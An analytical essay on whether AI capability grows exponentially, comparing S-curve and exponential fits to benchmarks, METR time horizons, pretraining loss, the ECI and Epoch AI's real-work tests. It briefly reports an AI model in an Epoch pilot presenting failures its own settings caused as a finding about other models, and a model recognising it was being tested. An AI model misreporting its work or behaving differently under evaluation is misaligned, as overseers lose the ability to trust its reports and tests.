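A benchmark's scores flatten near 100% even if models keep improving at the same pace. A technology can also follow an S-curve, in which a new method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it approaches physical or economic limits. Further progress then needs a different method. Only a flattening of the technology would be a reason to expect slower progress in AI.

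Aircraft speed records show a technology levelling off. The blogger Scott Alexander describes them in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). Three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each improved until it neared its limits and a better one took over. The record stopped rising in 1976, at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft.

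Forecasters have long joined such generations into one rising curve. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Ayres drew "envelope curves" over the S-curves of successive technologies. Ray Kurzweil later argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that computing had grown exponentially through five kinds of hardware, each taking over as the one before reached its limits. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, criticised how supporters of this idea chose their data points. Someone looking back over history can pick only the inventions that lie on a smooth curve.

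Benchmark charts are open to the same criticism. They also lack a common unit like kilometres per hour, so joined score curves can look smooth whatever the real pace of progress.

### Exponential curves drawn through percentages

An exponential has no maximum, so it can't be the right long-term curve for a percentage score. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a March 2026 post on the blog Splained, makes this criticism of four charts by the business professor Ethan Mollick.

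On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, scores ranged from about 12% to 94%. The fitted exponential reached 100% at the end of 2025, and the chart drew it as a flat line after that. The eight latest models all scored below the curve. If each model were equally likely to land above or below it, the chance of eight in a row below would be 1 in 256. Successive models have a lot in common, so the real chance is higher, but a run like this usually means the curve has the wrong shape.

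The chart for GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human professionals, had only five data points. The exponential curve fitted to them doubled every 237 days and reached 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would pass 100% about seven weeks later.

An exponential can still forecast well while scores are low, but on Humanity's Last Exam a straight line would have done just as well. The exponential fitted to its scores doubled about every eight months and would reach 100% in early 2027, which puts it near 50% in mid-2026. The best score by then was 55.5%. A straight line through 13.4% in early 2025 and 44.7% a year later gives a mid-2026 score in the mid-50s.

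Steady progress in AI would still produce smaller and smaller gains near the top of GPQA Diamond, so a slowdown there isn't evidence that AI itself is levelling off. If capability rises steadily and adds 1 to a model's log-odds on a test each year, the yearly gain in its score shrinks from 23 points in the middle of the range to 7 near the top, while the odds of a right answer grow exponentially. The post's conclusion that the charts show logistic, slowing improvement in AI therefore doesn't follow.

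The post's point about cost is stronger. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, the top-scoring model cost $8.08 per attempt, while a lower-scoring one from a few months earlier cost $0.28. A curve may rise partly because testers are spending more on each answer.

### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, so a plateau in it would be stronger evidence of slowing progress than a plateau in a percentage score. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

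Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania offered a different reading of METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

time horizon = ceiling × σ(a × release date + b)

The fit determines the ceiling, a and b. It put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the best models around that date were o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

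The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because they fitted their curve to the horizon itself, while METR fitted the exponential to its logarithm. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so missing it by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. Missing GPT-4's five minutes by a factor of two adds only 25. On a logarithmic scale, the error on GPT-4 would count about 50 times as much as the error on GPT-5. The S-curve's good fit therefore mostly reflects the last few models, while METR's exponential also has to match the early ones.

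The researchers also fitted a model with two components:

time horizon = scale × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

In this fit, base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve over time, and reasoning ability is zero for non-reasoning models. The idea is that gains from larger models and more data were levelling off when reasoning became the source of growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

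That forecast depends on the model having only two components. In the simplified version that the researchers analyse mathematically, all the S-curves are present from the start and each contributes less to the growth rate as it matures, so growth on a logarithmic chart can only slow down. The model can only produce a speed-up like the one in 2024 if a component starts to matter partway through, as reasoning does in the fitted version. Another such component would postpone the plateau again. Ge and colleagues say that researchers can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field, not from the data.

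### Measurements since the fit

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons of later models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the dates when METR added them.

| Model | Added by METR | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

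All four are above the implied ceiling of three to four hours. METR had published the result for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper's date, but the model wasn't among the 15 in the fit. That result alone was too uncertain to rule out the ceiling, since its 95% interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

Among the later results, the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and the interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. The comparison with earlier results is approximate because METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons, but it is still decisive because the low end for Mythos Preview is more than twice the implied ceiling.

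The seven-month exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours would have given about 7.6 hours by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The two-component model is harder to check, because its plateau was due to begin just as METR was running out of tasks long enough to test new models. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that level unreliable. A plateau on those tasks would therefore reflect the limits of the tests more than those of the models.

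In November METR added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential improvement plausible. Their S-curve quickly failed, which supports the idea that fits to this data are fragile but doesn't support a plateau. The later measurements don't justify the conference version's much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026).

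### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Every logistic curve starts out very close to an exponential. The relation between the two is

logistic value = exponential value × (1 − logistic value ÷ ceiling)

A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is therefore only 1% below the exponential it started on. The table also shows how an initial doubling time of four months lengthens as the curve rises.

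| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months |

METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. A logistic curve falls to half the value of the matching exponential only when it reaches half its ceiling, so no single measurement could reliably reveal the slowdown before then. Combining measurements from many models helps, but the fit must estimate the growth rate from the same data, so an early slowdown can be mistaken for a slightly lower growth rate.

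Small differences in the past can also mean enormous differences in the future. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today and the early doubling time was four months:

| Curve | Two years ago | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15.0 minutes | 16 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 1,600 hours | 15.1 minutes | 16 hours | 628 hours |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 160 hours | 16.6 minutes | 16 hours | 140 hours |

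The three curves differ by at most 11% two years ago, but by a factor of seven two years from now.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but this rules out only a low ceiling, because a logistic curve with a high ceiling would fit the data as well as the exponential. The second, better reason is that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

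A LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), found the same problem in real data. It fitted four curve shapes to METR's results, and all four matched about equally well. The steady exponential reaches one-month tasks around September 2028. Two accelerating curves get there in November 2027 and January 2028, and the curve with a ceiling almost never does. In the comments, a METR researcher guessed that data going back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth. The post's author added the older models and still found little difference in fit between the four.

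### Does a long trend deserve the benefit of the doubt?

In his reply to Ge and colleagues, Alexander accepts that exponential growth must end, but points out that this is little help in predicting when. He gives two other cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten earlier than it did. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for new solar power. The three cases show that this mistake is common, but he chose them for that purpose, and people also extrapolate trends for too long.

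He argues that the best way to forecast a plateau is to understand what drives the growth. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will slow. For AI, that would mean modelling things such as data-centre construction and algorithmic progress.

For anyone who has no such model, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it had lasted seven years and should last another seven. He puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22%, which matches this formula:

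chance of ending within s years = s ÷ (s + years so far)

The formula makes seven more years the median, so a shorter or longer life is equally likely. If seven years is the mean instead, the same Pareto family gives a chance of about 40%.

The start date matters even more. If the trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the formula gives a 55% chance of it ending within two years. The formula counts any change in the trend as an end, including a speed-up, so neither percentage is the chance of a plateau. Lindy's Law is a reasonable warning against assuming that growth will stop this year, but a poor way to predict how long growth will last.

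### When the vertical scale is itself in doubt

Time horizons are measured in human time, but equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They used the results to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

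A flat stretch like this can make steady progress look like a speed-up. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings. If each doubling needs a quarter of the usual gain in ability, models that normally double their horizon every seven months will cross the stretch in about seven months instead of 27.

Frontier models crossed most of this stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes. The flat stretch may therefore explain part of the faster growth in time horizons in 2024. It can't explain the following year's growth from about 50 minutes to 12 hours, roughly one doubling every three months.

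Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated these times in different ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, which moves the line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

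Errors that affect only the newest models are a greater problem, because those models largely determine whether the line seems to be bending. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had changed those for earlier models less.

METR's time horizons show a real increase in the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that this growth looks exponential, and METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. A forecast such as "models will complete half of one-week software tasks by a given date" can also be tested, if somebody builds enough of those tasks.

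The curve is exponential when progress is measured in hours of human work, but on another scale the same results could form a straight line or level off. The quality of the fit gives no reason to prefer one scale, so it can't show which shape AI capability itself is following. Only a complete halt would look the same on every scale that keeps the models in order. The line would be flat if new models stopped beating old ones on tasks hard enough to tell them apart.

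## Do measures that need no succession of benchmarks show the same trend?

Pretraining loss and time horizons have both improved greatly since 2023, but their periods of fast progress differ. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed from 2023 to late 2025, while time horizons and the ECI climbed steeply. In 2026 the loss fell about seven times as fast as before, but the ECI rose only modestly faster. Tests of AI on real office work are too recent to show a trend.

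### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better.

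For example, if a model gives the right token a probability of 80%, 50% and 10% for three successive tokens, the three values are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. The average is 1.07, the same as if the model had given the right token a probability of 34% each time.

Loss can be measured on the same text for every model, so nobody has to join an old test to a new one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers compare models by their loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

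The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI discussion, quotes staff who consider the company's codebase their best test text because models can't have memorised code that isn't public.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. These losses correspond to an average probability of 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for Astra.

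Most of the fall in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a fit of two joined lines, in which the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

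Anthropic's curve has no bend of that size. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's losses in reply to Pachocki. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, lists the values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
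| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss fell by about 0.017 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from there to Fable 5.2. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, or 1.8 times if the line ends at the unreleased model instead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own test data and units. The shapes of their curves can be compared but not the heights, and only OpenAI's curve shows a sevenfold acceleration.

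### How the choice of text affects the loss

A loss curve doesn't depend on a succession of benchmarks, but someone still has to choose the test text, and OpenAI chose code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the things developers still have to work out. A larger share would probably make new models' loss fall faster on code than on history or law, so OpenAI's curve could steepen without an equal improvement in predicting other kinds of text.

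A model's loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. A new model that divides the same text into 900 tokens and predicts the whole text equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. It looks worse only because the same total is spread over fewer tokens.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The change could hide an improvement in 2024, but it can't explain the steep fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Reporting the loss per character of text would remove the problem.

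Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. Because all the models are tested on the same text, much of the luck in choosing it affects them equally. But a small sample of one company's code is a narrow basis for a claim about AI in general.

### Why the loss and the ECI come apart

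Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models get rewards for good answers. He compares the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss | Internal ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

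From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A safety limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Anthropic's own models show the same mismatch, and the rate of exchange between loss and score keeps changing:

| Step | Fall in loss | Gain on the internal ECI |
|---|---|---|
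| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.000 | 10.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 | 0.029 | 29.4 points |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 points |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 0.011 | 4.8 points |

The score rose by almost the same amount in each of the last two steps, but the loss fell more than five times as much in the second. The two measures can also rank models differently. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

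Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse if a limit were based on it. For instance, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training or train on an additional objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would do a developer almost no harm, whereas lowering an ECI score would usually require a worse product or false reporting. There is less reason to suspect the published curves, because they mostly cover models that predate any such proposal.

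His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Among four recent models that Anthropic tested, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. This objection concerns safety policy and doesn't affect how well loss measures past progress.

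### Why a smooth loss curve is not a scale of capability

When a model is used to compress the test text, a given fall in loss saves the same amount of space whatever the starting loss. Loss is therefore an interval scale for prediction, but not for capability.

Because the loss is an average, very different improvements can lower it by the same amount. Suppose the average loss over 1,000 tokens falls by 0.01, so the total falls by 10. One model might achieve this by raising the probability of every correct token by a factor of about 1.01, which would hardly change what it can do. Another might raise the probability of just ten correct tokens from 30% to 82%. If those ten tokens are commands that a program needs, the second model can write programs that the first can't.

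A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that the loss on a whole collection of text falls smoothly during training, while the loss on individual passages rises and falls suddenly.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove. Some of it comes from choices no reader could predict, such as what a programmer names a variable. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An equal fall later might take the loss from 0.76 to 0.68. If the unpredictable part is 0.60, the first fall removed 21% of what models could still learn, and the second would remove 50%. If the unpredictable part is 0.30, the figures are 12% and 17%.

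Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The link at 0.76 became known only after a model had reached that loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Predicting a model's loss is therefore not yet enough to predict what it will be able to do.

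### Time horizons measure tasks in minutes

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit with a true zero, the minutes a person needs for a task.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's original paper, used 170 tasks. They comprised 66 single-step actions that take people 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. The researchers fitted this curve to each model's results:

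chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task time))

This is the ECI's formula with human time in place of estimated difficulty, so the difficulty steps come from how long people take rather than how models score. METR wrote the single-step tasks without looking at AI results, and most of the longer tasks were meant to be realistic rather than as hard as possible. This protects the trend from the kind of filtering that produced Humanity's Last Exam.

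The choice of tasks still affects the measured horizon. Every task must be one that can be scored automatically, and most need little knowledge of a wider project. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary work, though their scores on those tasks rose at a similar rate. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, but the trend was similar.

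The human time for a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems from METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor an hour may therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. Like an error in the human times, the choice of people shifts every horizon but changes the doubling time only if its effect varies with task length.

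### Does the exponential come from AI or from human time?

The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen over time far more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Each 6-percentage-point increase in that share corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The range of task lengths explains most of this ratio. From one second to 30 hours is about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model that mastered tasks in order of length would gain about 6 points every time its horizon doubled. The score and the logarithm of the horizon therefore summarize nearly the same results.

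One argument is that the exponential trend comes from how the time people need grows with difficulty. Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles that time, so that ten tasks take 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes. A model that masters one more step every six months climbs the difficulty scale at a constant rate, but its time horizon doubles with each step.

Some evidence supports this view. Psychologists often model the time people spend on test questions this way, with difficulty and skill multiplying the time instead of adding to it. The large gap between contractors and maintainers also suggests that skill and familiarity can multiply the time.

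Measuring capability in minutes also gives odd results. The horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so that one update added more hours than all earlier AI research combined. Few people who used both models would say the difference was that large.

The reply is that employers pay for workers' time. Eight hours of work costs twice as much as four, so a model that can take over the longer task may save twice as much money. On this view, the exponential trend in minutes is real because it tracks working time that people pay for.

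This is a good reason to use minutes for questions about labour costs, but it doesn't make minutes a measure of ability. Estimates of labour savings also need a correction for reliability, because a model fails half the time at its 50% horizon, and someone has to find and repair the failures. If checking takes longer as tasks get longer, the savings grow more slowly than the horizon.

### Converting the ECI into time horizons

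Ho and colleagues give a formula that converts their capability scores, C, into time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This is the fit that explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The table compares its results with METR's measurements.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | About 50 minutes |
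| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

All five results are within about a third of the measured value, although the measured horizons differ by a factor of nearly 30.

The formula also converts the ECI's trend. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so the horizon should grow each year by a factor of

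exp(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6

The 4.58 drops out because it is the same at the start and end of the year. To find the doubling time, divide the logarithm of 2 by the yearly growth in the logarithm of the horizon:

12 months × 0.693 ÷ 2.03 = 4.1 months

The study's main text gives about five months, but the same calculation in a footnote gives four. The uncertainty in the 0.55 gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months. METR's seven-month estimate covers the years since 2019, and four months is close to METR's trend after it sped up in 2024.

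The straight line on the ECI and the exponential curve in minutes therefore show almost the same trend on two scales. Their shapes differ mostly because of the scale, so neither shape is evidence that progress is explosive or gentle.

### A test on real work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a model's score is the share it meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

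Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

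The two leaders also scored close together on the ECI. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. By late October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra failed despite holding the top two places on the ECI.

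The results don't contradict the ECI's rising trend, because a model can improve a lot before anyone accepts its work. As with long tasks made up of many short actions, one failure is enough to make the result unacceptable. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets 65% of them on average completes about 1% of tasks perfectly. A model that meets 90% completes about 35% of tasks perfectly, and one that meets 99% completes about 90%. The share of acceptable work can therefore stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, even if the average score rises steadily.

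Some requirements are much easier to meet than others, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job. The pass mark is more meaningful because it is based on what Epoch AI expects of people and doesn't change when models improve.

The choice of tasks does depend on what the models can do, though. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Like dropping the solved questions from CritPt, this lowers the average score and can hide progress. The removed task is good evidence of progress, since Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. A dated list of tasks automated in this way would show a trend without any scores.

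### What people will pay

Dollars are another unit with a true zero. If a customer would pay $10 for a task done by an older model and $15 for the same task done by a newer one, the improvement is worth $5 to that customer. Repeating the comparison with the same tasks over several years would show how the value of new models changes.

Prices alone are a poor substitute, because they also depend on competition and the cost of computing. Willingness to pay can flatten for the same reason as a benchmark score, once a cheap model does the job well enough. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2, so they test models only in fields where they expect frontier AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. A trend measured in money would therefore also depend on which tasks are sampled,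 since new models might add little value in routine office work but much more in chip design.

### Is the agreement independent confirmation?

Two measures that both improve over several years will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise barely related. Across the five OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, the strong correlation between loss and the internal ECI depends on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The correlation is −0.88 with Astra included (negative because a lower loss is better) and +0.08 without it. Loss clearly separates Astra from the other four models but is almost no help in ordering those four.

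The correlation between the ECI and time horizons deserves some of the same caution, because it also covers models from several years. It is stronger evidence than the correlation with loss, because Ho and colleagues tested their formula on models they hadn't used to fit it. But the ECI now includes METR's results, and both measures are weighted towards programming and other work that a computer can mark. If AI companies concentrate on such work, both will rise faster than a broader measure would.

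Pretraining loss is the most independent of these measures because it involves no graded tasks or estimates of difficulty. It supports the claim that models have improved since 2023, but not that they improved at a steady pace, since OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during some of the ECI's fastest growth. Reinforcement learning is a good explanation for that difference, but pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so it can't confirm the ECI's pace in those years.

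Improvement in both the loss and the ECI sped up in 2026, which is better evidence of a real acceleration than either would be alone. The size of the speedup differs greatly between them, with a factor of seven for OpenAI's loss and about 1.3 for the ECI. The real-work test could provide a more independent check because its pass mark comes from human employees, but two rounds about a month apart can't show whether progress is speeding up.
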